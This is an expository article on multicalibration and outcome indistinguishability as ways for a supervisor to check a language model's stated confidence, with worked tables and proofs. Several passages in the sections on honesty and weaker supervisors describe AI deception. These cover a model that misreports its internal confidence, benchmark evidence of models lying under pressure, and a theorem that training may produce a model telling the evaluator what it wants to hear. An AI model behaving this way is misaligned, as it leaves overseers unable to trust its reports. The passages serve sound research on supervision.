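# Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability: calibration relative to the tests a supervisor can run

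## Calibration and what an overall check can miss

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are two standards from theoretical computer science for judging a system that assigns probabilities to events, such as the chance that a patient survives five years or that a language model's answer is correct. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed multicalibration to protect groups of people whom a prediction algorithm might serve poorly. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) borrowed from cryptography the idea of asking whether any test of limited power can distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones. Both standards build on calibration, an older standard familiar from weather forecasting. For example, it should rain on about 30 percent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30 percent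 chance of rain.

### Cases, outcomes and true probabilities

A case is whatever the prediction is about, and its outcome is 0 or 1. For a language model that answers questions, a case is a question together with the model's answer, and the outcome is 1 if the answer is correct. A predictor is a function that gives each case a probability that its outcome is 1, so a model that adds "I am 70 percent sure" to its answers is a predictor of its own correctness. The supervisor is the person or program that decides how far to trust the predictor's probabilities, using only a record of past cases and their outcomes.

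The theory also assumes a true probability, written p*, which is the probability of the outcome given everything recorded about the case. Nobody observes p*, and its meaning is unclear for an event that happens only once. Dwork and colleagues point out that it can't always be defined as the fraction of cases with the same record that turned out 1, because the records may be so detailed that no two cases share one. They keep p* anyway as a modelling device and allow it to be 0 or 1. Those are often the natural values for answers to factual questions. For example, the text of a sum and its proposed answer already determines whether the answer is right, even if checking it takes a long time.

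A supervisor can check calibration without knowing p*, which is much of its appeal. The standard definition comes from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) by Dawid, a statistician who doubted that the "true" probability of rain on a given day was a practically meaningful idea. For each forecast value, his definition uses the long-run proportion of rainy days among the days when the forecast was close to that value. Plotting this proportion against the forecast gives the forecaster's calibration curve, and the forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal.

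All the cases to which a predictor gives the same probability v form a level set. The predictor is calibrated if, in each level set, a fraction of about v turn out 1. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues write the condition in terms of p*. With S_v for the level set and α for a small tolerance, it reads

$$\left|\,v-\mathbb{E}_{i\sim S_v}[p^*_i]\,\right|\le \alpha .$$

When a level set is large and its outcomes are reasonably independent, the fraction of ones is close to the average of p*, so the two versions agree up to sampling error. We can therefore check a condition on p*, which we cannot observe, by counting outcomes.

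Checking calibration at each predicted value can reveal errors that a check of the overall average misses. Suppose p* is 1/2 for every case, and a predictor assigns 1 to an arbitrary half of the cases and 0 to the rest. The average prediction is right even though every prediction is off by 1/2. The predictor fails the calibration check because only half of the cases assigned 1 have outcome 1.

### Two errors that cancel

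Calibration is still an easy test to pass. Dawid noted that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated, though such forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a language model counterpart that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Suppose such a model has answered 1,000 questions, half medical and half legal.

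| | Answers | Stated confidence | Right | Fraction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 500 | 0.7 | 450 | 0.9 |
| Legal | 500 | 0.7 | 250 | 0.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.7 | 700 | 0.7 |

A supervisor who checks the 1,000 answers together finds no problem. Yet the stated confidence is 20 points too low for medicine and 20 points too high for law, and a law firm that acts on every answer marked 0.7 will be wrong half the time. Chance is not a plausible explanation for gaps this large, because if every answer had a 0.7 chance of being right, the fraction right in a group of 500 would typically differ from 0.7 by about two points.

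The overall check misses this because all 1,000 answers sit in one level set and the check uses only the total number right. A split of 450 and 250 passes, and so would 350 and 350, or 500 and 200. Collecting more answers in the same mixture would only narrow the error bar. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, doesn't reveal the problem either. It is 0.21 here, which is also what the model would score if every answer really had a 0.7 chance of being right. A predictor that said 0.9 for medicine and 0.5 for law would score better, at 0.17, but the supervisor has no such predictor to compare with. Any score computed only from pairs of confidence and correctness has the same defect, because it doesn't use the topic of the question.

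The evidence on how often this happens in real models is mixed. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) first generated 10,000 artificial cases in three clusters and made the predictor overconfident in one cluster and underconfident in another. The overall calibration curve was still close to the diagonal. They then examined twelve language models on four benchmarks. Errors often varied with the kind of input, though some combinations of model and benchmark showed much the same bias throughout.

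*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) provides a medical example. The model was mildly underconfident overall. In most conditions it was right every time while stating a confidence of 75 to 85%. But in one condition, where signs of moderate Alzheimer-type disease competed with conflicting information, it was right 44.4% of the time at a mean confidence of 72.8%. That condition had only nine trials, so the percentages deserve little weight, but the legal half of the table shows the same pattern of a reassuring average that hides a poorly calibrated subset.

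Other failures show up when all the answers are pooled, without any division into groups. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of recent frontier models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 out of 100 while being right about 82% of the time. Errors on different kinds of question also don't always point in opposite directions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions of four kinds. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four, whereas Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from books, and slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there. A supervisor has to rule out cancellation by some means other than the overall number.

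### Why not every subset

An average can hide miscalibration in forty groups as well as in two. Requiring calibration on every subset of cases would rule this out, but that can't be achieved.

Some subsets contain a single case, and calibration on such a subset means that the prediction is within α of that case's p*. A predictor that is calibrated on every subset is therefore within α of p* on every case. Requiring calibration only on large subsets is almost as demanding. Consider the set of all cases on which the predictor is too low by more than α. This set is a subset even if no one could list its members, and the predictor fails on it. If the predictor passes on every large subset, this set must be small, and so must the set of cases on which the predictor is too high by more than α. The predictor is then close to p* on almost all cases. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues write that the demand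 "would essentially require perfect predictions".

No finite sample reveals p*, because each case shows its outcome only once. A supervisor who sees a correct answer can't tell whether p* was 1 or 0.7, since an answer with a p* of 0.7 is also correct seven times in ten. Each of the 1,000 answers may have had a 0.7 chance of being right, or 700 may have been bound to be right and 300 bound to be wrong. Dwork and colleagues show more generally that outcomes alone cannot establish whether every true probability is either 0 or 1.

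A cruder problem is that anyone who picks the subset after seeing the outcomes can make almost any predictor look miscalibrated. On the 300 wrong answers in the table, for example, the model's confidence was always 0.7 and its accuracy is zero by selection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with two cities. A forecaster gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her city's sunny days got a much gloomier forecast than B's, though they were just as sunny. But nobody could have identified those days beforehand. Dawid had imposed the same restriction on tests of daily forecasts, requiring the tester to decide whether to include a day before knowing its weather.

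So the subsets have to come from rules. A group is a subset of cases that a stated rule can pick out from what is recorded about them other than the outcome, such as medical questions or answers that cite a statute. The test class is the collection of groups the supervisor can compute. The workable demand is calibration on every group in the test class, which is multicalibration in outline. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider rules such as combinations of four attributes or small decision trees, and the groups may overlap freely. A subset drawn at random, by contrast, generally has no description much shorter than a list of its members.

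Whether the check catches the problem depends on which groups the class contains. The model in the table fails if the class contains "medical" and "legal". Suppose instead that the supervisor records only whether an answer is long or short, and that each topic splits evenly between the two. The long answers then include 250 medical ones, of which 225 are right, and 250 legal ones, of which 125 are right, so 350 out of 500 are right, or 0.7. The same is true of the short answers. The model therefore passes on every group in this class, although it is still miscalibrated on legal answers.

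Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard this as a reason not to fix the groups in advance, since in language the badly calibrated regions may not match any label anyone has thought of. Their method searches for these regions by averaging the difference between outcome and confidence over neighbouring cases, and it learns which cases to count as neighbours so that the averages are as far from zero as possible. Without a restraint, it would put every case in its own neighbourhood and report noise as miscalibration, so they add a penalty for neighbourhoods that are too small. This is the every-subset problem again, and the penalty serves the same purpose as a restricted class. Searching for groups is sensible, but it still requires a limit on what counts as a group.

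### What outcomes can settle

One reason to start with calibration is that outcomes can show when a model's confidence is miscalibrated, though a supervisor might reasonably want something closer to trustworthiness. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a calibration check needs only a confidence and a correctness judgement for each answer, and that most current benchmarks already supply both. Yet none of the nine recent model reports they reviewed includes calibration. Open-ended writing is harder to check because it is unclear what a correct answer would be.

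Truthfulness means that statements match the world, while honesty means that they match the speaker's beliefs. Usage varies, and the survey *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) includes both in its definition of honesty, but the distinction is useful here. Suppose two models both produced the table above. One internally puts its medical answers at 0.9 and its legal answers at 0.5, but reports 0.7 for both. The other has no better estimate than 0.7 and reports it faithfully. Because their records are identical, a supervisor who sorts outcomes by topic can see that 0.7 is wrong for legal answers but can't tell which model gave them.

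Measuring honesty requires separate access to what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) infers belief by asking a model about a fact several times in neutral terms. It then asks again in a situation that rewards a false answer, and counts a contradiction as a lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computation spent on training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). This is useful evidence, but because the benchmark infers belief from other statements, it assumes that the neutral answers are sincere. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

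Training on outcomes is not guaranteed to close the gap either. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an evaluator that rewards the answers it judges true. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. An honest model earns full reward, but so does a model that gives whatever answer it predicts the evaluator would judge true. If the training procedure does not favor one equally capable model over another, it may produce either. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce the second model.

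That problem arises because the evaluator knows less than the model. A weaker supervisor, meaning a person or smaller model that checks a more capable system, is in the same position. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this situation experimentally in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Because nobody could yet test humans on superhuman models, they used small models in place of the humans and trained large models on the small models' labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap between that supervisor's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct labels.

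A supervisor who only checks a model's confidence has an easier job in one respect than one who teaches the model. It doesn't need to be able to answer the question, because it can wait to learn whether the answer was right, for example when a program runs or crashes or a court rules. But the supervisor's limited ability still restricts which groups it can check. Suppose the model's legal answers go wrong mainly when a later court has overruled the case they cite, and the supervisor cannot tell an overruled case from a standing one. Then the test class does not include the group of answers that cite overruled cases.

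## Multicalibration and the procedure that achieves it

Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated, within stated tolerances, on every group in the test class. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed it for decisions such as lending. Suppose people in one community repay loans less often than average, and a lender gives every applicant from that community the same low probability, equal to the community's repayment rate. The predictions are calibrated on the community, but its creditworthy members never get a loan. Earlier work on fairness had required calibration only on a few large groups, such as races or genders, and this lender would pass that test. The lender fails multicalibration if the test class contains a rule that picks out the creditworthy members, perhaps from their income and payment history, even if the rule doesn't mention the community.

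### The definition and its tolerances

The definition has three parameters. C is the test class, α is the error it tolerates, and γ is the smallest share of all cases that a group in C may have. With γ = 0.05, for example, every group contains at least one case in twenty. Write f_i for the probability that the predictor gives to case i, and S_v for the cases in a group S that receive the probability v. The predictor is α-calibrated on S if we can set aside at most a fraction α of the group so that the remaining cases, S′, satisfy

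$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{i\sim S_v\cap S'}\,[f_i-p^*_i]\,\right|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } v.$$

It is α-multicalibrated on C if it is α-calibrated on every group in C. The true probabilities p* always pass.

The definition exempts a fraction α of each group because some level sets are very small. If a model reports its confidence to six decimal places and no two answers share a value, every level set contains one answer, and the definition would again require calibration on single cases, which is unworkable. Rounding the predictions into bins helps, but a bin may still contain only three legal answers, and three outcomes are too few to estimate an average reliably.

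Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of width λ, treat each bin as one level set, and skip any bin that holds less than a fraction αλ of the group. There are 1/λ bins, so the skipped bins together hold less than a fraction α of the group. With α and λ both at 0.1, the check skips any bin that holds under 1% of the group. If the group is 5% of all cases, the smallest set it still checks contains one in every 2,000 cases. A record of 1,000 answers, like the one in the medical and legal example, would contain half a case from such a set on average.

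The tolerance α applies to the average error within each level set. If it applied instead to a level set's total error divided by the size of the whole population, a badly wrong predictor could pass by scattering its predictions over thousands of values. Each level set could then be so small that its total error stayed below the tolerance even when its average error was large.

The definition leaves the choice of C open. In *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024) prefer to define groups by clusters in the population rather than by rules about recorded features.

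### Multiaccuracy

A weaker demand drops the level sets. A predictor is multiaccurate on C if, for every group S in C,

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{i\sim S}\,[f_i-p^*_i]\,\right|\le\alpha .$$

Multiaccuracy requires only that the average prediction match the average outcome on each group. Multicalibration with error α implies multiaccuracy with error 2α, because the cases that multicalibration exempts can add at most another α to the average error.

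The medical and legal example already fails multiaccuracy, the weaker demand, because the stated confidence is 0.2 too high on legal answers. A predictor can be multiaccurate without being multicalibrated if its errors cancel inside a group. In an example from *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022), half of the cases have a 70% chance of outcome 1 and the other half have a 30% chance. The predictor assigns 1 to the first half and 0 to the second. Its average prediction equals the average outcome, 0.5, so it is multiaccurate if the class contains only the whole population. It is not calibrated, because only 70% of the cases assigned a 1 have outcome 1.

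Multiaccuracy would also catch this error if the class contained each half as a group, but a supervisor may have no rule that separates the halves. Multicalibration doesn't need one, because the predictor's own values separate them. This matters when the supervisor is weaker than the model, since the model may sort its answers by features that the supervisor can't compute. If that sorting affects the stated confidence, the supervisor can sort by confidence instead.

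Error rates can be misleading here because they can make the overconfident predictor look better than the true probabilities. Gopalan and colleagues look at the average prediction among cases whose outcome was 0, where a lower number seems better. The overconfident predictor scores 0.3, while the true probabilities score 0.42 (the paper prints 0.58 for the true probabilities, but that is their average among cases with outcome 1).

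### The repair, step by step

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibrated predictors exist by giving a procedure that builds one. The procedure starts either by giving every case the probability 1/2 or from an existing model's predictions.

1. Sort the current predictions into bins of width λ.
2. For each group in C and each bin, take the cases that belong to both. Skip the set if it is too small. Otherwise compare the average prediction with the fraction of outcomes that are 1.
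3. If the two differ by more than α, add the difference to every prediction in the set, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new predictions. When a full pass finds nothing to change, give all the cases in each bin their average prediction and stop.

Now take the 1,000 medical and legal answers, all with a stated confidence of 0.7. Let C contain the two topics, and set α and λ to 0.1. To track the procedure's progress, assume that p* is 0.9 for every medical answer and 0.5 for every legal one. Each prediction is then off by 0.2, and the mean squared distance from p* is 0.04.

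All 500 medical answers are in the bin that contains 0.7. Their average prediction is 0.7 and the fraction right is 0.9, so the procedure adds 0.2 to each prediction, which brings it to 0.9. Half of the cases now have no error, and the distance is 0.02. The legal answers are still at 0.7 but only half are right, so the procedure subtracts 0.2 from each prediction, which brings it to 0.5 and the distance to 0. The next pass changes nothing.

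This was easy because the two groups don't overlap. When groups overlap, correcting the predictions for one can worsen calibration on another. Suppose 400 of the medical answers are long, 400 of the legal answers are short, and C also contains "long" and "short". If the procedure checks length first, it makes four updates.

| Update | Answers in the set | Average prediction | Fraction right | Distance afterwards |
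|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.0400 |
| Long, at 0.7 | 500 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.0328 |
| Short, at 0.7 | 500 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.0256 |
| Medical, at 0.58 | 100 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.0154 |
| Legal, at 0.82 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.0051 |

The first update makes the predictions for the 100 long legal answers worse, moving them from 0.2 too high to 0.32 too high, and the procedure corrects them only at the fourth update. It leaves the prediction for the long medical answers at 0.82, which is still off by 0.08, because that gap is within the tolerance. The last step then sets the prediction for every legal answer to their average, 0.564.

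The checks can run in any order. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (October 2026) treats the possible sequences of repairs as paths through a tree and follows a greedy path, taking the repair with the largest gain at each step. In this example, the greedy rule would start with a topic, which gains 0.02 compared with 0.0072 for length, and would finish in two updates.

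### Why the repairs come to an end

Even if repairs undo one another, the procedure doesn't cycle, because every update reduces the mean squared distance between the predictions and p*. The predictions for some cases can still get worse.

Let T be the set that the procedure is about to shift, let m be its share of all cases, and let g be the average of p* − f over T. The shift adds g to every prediction in T and leaves the other cases alone. The distance therefore falls by

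$$m\,\mathbb{E}_{i\sim T}\!\left[(p^*_i-f_i)^2-(p^*_i-f_i-g)^2\right]=m\,(2g\cdot g-g^2)=m\,g^2 .$$

So the fall is the mass m of the set times the square of the gap g. Cutting predictions off at 0 and 1 can only bring them closer to p*, which lies in that range. In the first run above, each update had m = 1/2 and |g| = 0.2, so the fall was 0.02.

A supervisor has to estimate g from outcomes. If the shift misses g by η, then by the same algebra the distance falls by m(g² − η²), so the update still helps as long as the error is smaller than the gap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues estimate the fraction to within α/4 and shift only where the true gap is at least α/2, so each update lowers the distance by at least mα²/16.

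The supervisor can't observe the distance either, but can estimate the Brier score, whose expected value is the distance plus the average of p*(1 − p*). That average doesn't depend on the predictor, so each update lowers both the distance and the expected Brier score by the same amount. In the medical and legal example, the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.19 to 0.17. If p* were instead 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, p*(1 − p*) would always be 0, and the distance would fall from 0.21 to 0.17. The procedure would make the same two updates and end with the same predictions, but they would be far from p* on every legal answer.

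Counting the updates takes only a little arithmetic. The distance is at most 1 at the start and can never go below 0. A set that the procedure shifts holds at least a fraction αλ of some group, and the group holds at least a fraction γ of all cases, so m is at least αλγ. Leaving constants aside, each update lowers the distance by at least α² times that, which is α³λγ. If the bins are as wide as the tolerance, so that λ = α, there can be at most about

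$$\frac{1}{\alpha^4\gamma}$$

updates. Two of the four factors of α come from the squared gap, one from the number of bins, and one from the rule for skipping small sets.

For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05 this gives 200,000 updates, before constants. The last averaging step leaves a guarantee of α + λ, or 2α, so a supervisor who wants a final error of 0.1 has to run the procedure with α = 0.05, which multiplies the count by 16. Estimation error multiplies it by another 16, and starting from 1/2, where the distance is at most 1/4, divides it by 4. The full bound is then 12.8 million updates, for a worst case in which every failing set is as small as the rules allow and barely fails. The corresponding bound for multiaccuracy is about 1/(α²γ), or 2,000 updates before constants, because each of its updates shifts a whole group.

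Later methods change parts of the procedure but measure progress the same way. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) applies this measure to predictions over K possible outcomes, with a different notion of failure and an error tolerance ε. Each repair lowers the Brier score by at least ε²/K, so the procedure makes at most on the order of K/ε² repairs. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) describes a general scheme in which each test can depend on the group, the bin or both. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for both squared error and logarithmic loss. When a group fails, one more correction lowers the loss by an amount that depends on the size of the failure.

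Some methods also avoid bins or a fixed list of groups. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) doesn't round the predictions at each iteration, and *MCGrad* (2025) doesn't require anyone to specify the groups beforehand.

### The size of the repaired predictor

The bound on updates also limits how complicated the final predictor has to be. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure complexity by circuit size, roughly the number of elementary logical operations needed to compute a prediction. Suppose that a circuit of size at most s can test membership in any group in C. The procedure's predictor is then a chain of corrections. It starts from 1/2, and for each update it tests whether the case belongs to the group and whether the current prediction is in the bin. If both are true, it adds a stored number. Each link in the chain costs about s operations plus some arithmetic, so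 the total is

$$O\!\left(\frac{s}{\alpha^4\gamma}\right).$$

With the numbers above, that is 200,000 times s, up to constants. If each group test takes 1,000 operations, the total is 200 million operations, which is large for a formula but small compared with a modern language model. If a supervisor starts from a model's stated confidence, the resulting predictor is the model followed by a chain of this size, and the model doesn't need to be retrained.

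The number of groups in C doesn't appear in the bound. C may contain billions of groups, but the chain includes only those that triggered an update. (Finding them among the billions is another matter, and can be much harder than making the corrections.)

The complexity of p* doesn't appear either, which is more surprising. The procedure uses only the averages of p* on certain sets, and each average enters the chain as a single stored number. The bound on the number of updates uses the initial distance to p*, but that is at most 1 for any p*, so the bound depends only on α, λ and γ.

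Suppose someone tossed a fair coin beforehand for each case in a large population and set p* to 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A circuit that reproduces p* has to store the tosses in some form, so it grows with the population. Yet the constant prediction 1/2 is very likely to be nearly calibrated on every large group with a short rule, because short rules can't predict the tosses. A predictor can therefore be multicalibrated and still be off by 1/2 on every case. The difficulty of passing depends on the groups in the test class, and a supervisor with simple tests can get a predictor that passes them without anyone having learned p*.

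### Accuracy, and fairness criteria that conflict with it

Meeting so many conditions sacrifices essentially no accuracy as measured by squared error, as the proof that the procedure stops indicates. When a supervisor starts from a model's predictions and repairs them, every update lowers the mean squared distance to p*, provided the estimates are good enough. Only the final averaging within bins can raise it slightly.

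Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove a version that compares the result with other predictors. Let h be any predictor, perhaps a large neural network with excellent accuracy and poor calibration. Add the level sets of h to the test class and let f be multicalibrated on the enlarged class. Consider the cases to which h gives v and f gives u. If f is exactly calibrated on them, p* averages u there, and expanding the square gives

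$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-v)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-u)^2\big]+(u-v)^2 .$$

So h's squared error exceeds f's by exactly the square of the change. Wherever f differs from h, it is an improvement on average. In the medical and legal example, each prediction moved by 0.2, so the squared error fell by 0.2², or 0.04.

With approximate calibration the gain shrinks by at most 4α + λ, and skipping small level sets reduces it by up to another α. Setting λ = α gives the published result: f's mean squared error is at most 6α worse than that of the best predictor in any chosen collection, as long as the class includes the level sets of every predictor in that collection. This bound is weak at practical tolerances. At α = 0.1 it allows f's error to be 0.6 worse, whereas the constant prediction 1/2 is never more than 0.25 from p* in mean squared distance. The bound is informative only when α is below about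 0.04. At α = 0.01, with γ still 0.05, the limit on updates rises to 2 billion. The step-by-step argument is more useful than this bound to a supervisor who has one model to repair.

Other fairness criteria do conflict with accuracy. One, called balance, requires that cases with outcome 1 receive the same average prediction in every group, and likewise for cases with outcome 0. The mayor who complained that her city's sunny days had received gloomy forecasts was asking for balance. The original model in our example satisfies balance because every answer gets 0.7. After the repair, right answers get 0.9 in medicine and 0.5 in law, so making the predictions correct destroys balance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues cite several proofs that calibration and balance can't both hold except in degenerate cases.

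Their more serious example is Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genetics company that equalized its error rates across populations would have to understate the risk for Ashkenazi customers. Multicalibration would require accurate predictions for both populations and for the groups within each that the test class can identify.

The opposing argument is that p* may itself be the product of injustice. If a community's members earn less because of past discrimination, an accurate prediction of repayment perpetuates that discrimination, and a lender might deliberately depart from it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept this and claim only that multicalibration prevents a learning procedure from adding its own errors to what the data contain. Multicalibration also does not help when the data contain too little information. If the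 lender records only applicants' communities, no rule can pick out the creditworthy applicants.

The second objection applies in full to a supervisor checking whether answers are right. The first mostly does not, because such a supervisor rarely has a reason to want a confidence that differs from the chance that the answer is right.

### Between the two demands

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are the ends of a scale. Gopalan and colleagues write both as one condition. Let c_i be 1 if case i is in the group and 0 otherwise, let y_i be its outcome, and let w be a weight that depends on the prediction. The condition is

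$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c_i\,w(f_i)\,(y_i-f_i)\big]\,\right|\le\alpha$$

for every group in C and every weight in a chosen family. A constant weight gives multiaccuracy. Weights that are 1 inside a bin and 0 outside give full multicalibration. In between are the powers of the prediction. Degree-2 multicalibration uses the weights 1 and f, and degree k uses the powers up to f^(k−1).

Degree 2 is enough to rule out the predictor that assigned 1 to cases with a 70% chance and 0 to cases with a 30% chance. With w = f, only the cases assigned a 1 count, and the expression is half of 0.7 − 1, or −0.15. In general, the condition makes the average of f² over a group equal to the average of f·p*, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average of f² is no larger than the average of p*². Since the means of f and p* also agree, the predictions can't vary more within a group than the true probabilities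 do. In this example, the predictions had a variance of 0.25, against 0.04 for p*. Multiaccuracy doesn't give the same guarantees, and Gopalan and colleagues construct a multiaccurate predictor, fitted by ordinary least squares, whose predictions are negatively correlated with the outcomes inside one of the groups.

Checks at degree 2 miss some errors. Suppose a predictor gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to equal thirds of a group, and the fractions with outcome 1 are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The errors average to zero, whether unweighted or weighted by the predictions. But the prediction for the middle third is off by 0.2, which a check by bins would find.

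A weakness of checking calibration by bins is that a tiny change in the predictions can change the result. Suppose half of the cases have outcome 1, half have outcome 0, and the predictor gives 1/2 to all of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the predictions rise to 0.501 for the first half and fall to 0.499 for the second, the two halves may land in different bins, one with every outcome 1 and the other with every outcome 0, and the check then fails. The same change barely affects the low-degree conditions. Which behavior is preferable depends on the purpose. The sudden failure is useful to a supervisor who acts on it, because moving the predictions to 1 and 0 would remove all the error, though it seems out of proportion to such a small change.

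The main advantage of low degrees is that they require less data when there are many possible outcomes. The number of labelled cases that full multicalibration needs grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, while for a fixed degree it grows only polynomially. For two outcomes, Gopalan and colleagues bound the number of updates by 16/α², which is 1,600 at α = 0.1 and does not depend on γ. This bound is not directly comparable with the 200,000, because their α measures error against the whole population. A group with 5% of the cases can contribute at most 0.05 to the expression, so at α = 0.1 it passes whatever predictions its members receive. To hold the average error on such a group to 0.1, the supervisor has to set α to 0.005, which raises the bound to 640,000.

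## Outcome indistinguishability and how much access the tester has

Another way to judge a predictor is to use it to simulate outcomes. For each real case, we make up an outcome by tossing a coin whose bias is the predicted probability. For an answer with a stated confidence of 0.7, the made-up outcome will be "right" seven times in ten. If a supervisor can't tell made-up outcomes from real ones, no test the supervisor can run will show a fault in the predictor. Outcome indistinguishability (OI) makes this idea precise. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are versions of OI, and stronger versions cover a supervisor who can ask the model extra questions or read its code.

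### Real and modelled outcomes

A distinguisher is a procedure A that sees a case with an outcome and outputs 0 or 1. Dwork and colleagues compare its behavior on real outcomes and on modelled ones, with cases from the same population both times. The real outcome o*_i is 1 with probability p*_i. The modelled outcome õ_i is 1 with probability f_i, the predictor's value for the case. The predictor satisfies OI with tolerance ε if every A in the test class satisfies

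$$\left|\,\Pr\big[A(i,o^*_i;f)=1\big]-\Pr\big[A(i,\tilde o_i;f)=1\big]\,\right|\le\varepsilon .$$

The left side is the distinguishing advantage of A. The f after the semicolon stands for A's access, if any, to the predictor.

A predictor is judged by how close the share of modelled outcomes on which A outputs 1 is to the share of real outcomes on which it does. If A outputs 1 on 90% of real outcomes, a predictor with a share of 89% on modelled outcomes does better than one with 99%. An output of 1 is therefore neither good nor bad, unlike a pass on the tests in the forecasting literature.

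A little algebra makes the advantage easier to work with. Let δ_i = A(i, 1) − A(i, 0). This is 1 if A outputs 1 only when the outcome is 1, −1 if it does so only when the outcome is 0, and 0 if it ignores the outcome. On case i, A outputs 1 with probability A(i, 0) + p*_i δ_i for real outcomes and A(i, 0) + f_i δ_i for modelled ones. Subtracting and averaging over cases gives an advantage of

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*_i-f_i)\,\delta_i\big]\,\right| .$$

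A distinguisher therefore has a large advantage only if its δ lines up with the predictor's errors.

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the definition with a population in which p* is 1 for half of the cases and 0 for the other half, and no efficient procedure can guess which half a case belongs to much better than chance. Consider the predictor that gives 1/2 to every case. Its error is +1/2 on the ones and −1/2 on the zeros, so the advantage of A is a quarter of the difference between the average δ on the ones and the average δ on the zeros. If that difference were substantial, running A would help someone guess the half, which by assumption no efficient procedure can do. The predictor therefore passes every efficient distinguisher, although it is off by 1/2 on every case. (Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that an incorrect model can pass every efficient inspection.)

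Pseudorandom functions from cryptography can generate populations of this kind. Such a function uses a secret key to turn each input into bits that look like coin tosses to any efficient observer without the key. Someone with the key could predict every outcome, so a test that used the key could tell the predictor's simulated outcomes from the real ones.

Dwork and colleagues find it too strong to require that nobody can tell the predicted probabilities from the true ones. One possible distinguisher sees a real outcome o and a probability p, and outputs 0 with probability |o − p|. In the population with two halves, the true probability always equals the outcome, so the distinguisher never outputs 0 when given true probabilities. Given the prediction 1/2, it outputs 0 half the time. When p* is always close to 0 or 1, this one simple distinguisher rules out every predictor that isn't close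 to p*. A supervisor also couldn't run the comparison, because it requires p*, whereas OI requires only outcomes.

### From groups to distinguishers and back

Each group S defines a distinguisher that outputs 1 if the case is in S and the outcome is 1. For the 1,000 medical and legal answers, all with a stated confidence of 0.7, the distinguishers output 1 at the following rates.

| A outputs 1 when the answer is | Real outcomes | Modelled outcomes | Advantage |
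|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| medical and right | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| legal and right | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| medical and right, or legal and wrong | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Half of the answers are medical and 90% of those are right, which gives 0.45. The modelled outcomes are right only 70% of the time, which gives 0.35. The advantage is 0.1, and dividing it by the group's share of the cases, 0.5, recovers the gap of 0.2 between stated confidence and accuracy. The same holds for any group, because the probability that a case is in S and has outcome 1 is the share of S times the average outcome in S. The advantage is then

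$$\Pr[i\in S]\cdot\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{i\sim S}[p^*_i-f_i]\,\right| .$$

Multiaccuracy limits the second factor. A supervisor who wants multiaccuracy with error α on groups that each hold at least a fraction γ of the cases can therefore require OI with ε = αγ. For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, ε is 0.005.

In the other direction, every distinguisher A defines two groups, the cases on which it outputs 1 if the outcome is 1 and the cases on which it outputs 1 if the outcome is 0. For the distinguisher in the last row of the table, these are the medical answers and the legal answers. A's advantage is at most the sum, over the two groups, of the group's share of cases times the gap between its average prediction and average outcome. For this distinguisher, the sum is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, which matches the table. A predictor that is multiaccurate with error ε/2 on both groups therefore has an advantage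 of at most ε against A.

Deciding whether a case is in S takes about as much computation as running the matching distinguisher, so a supervisor with limited computation can think in terms of either groups or distinguishers.

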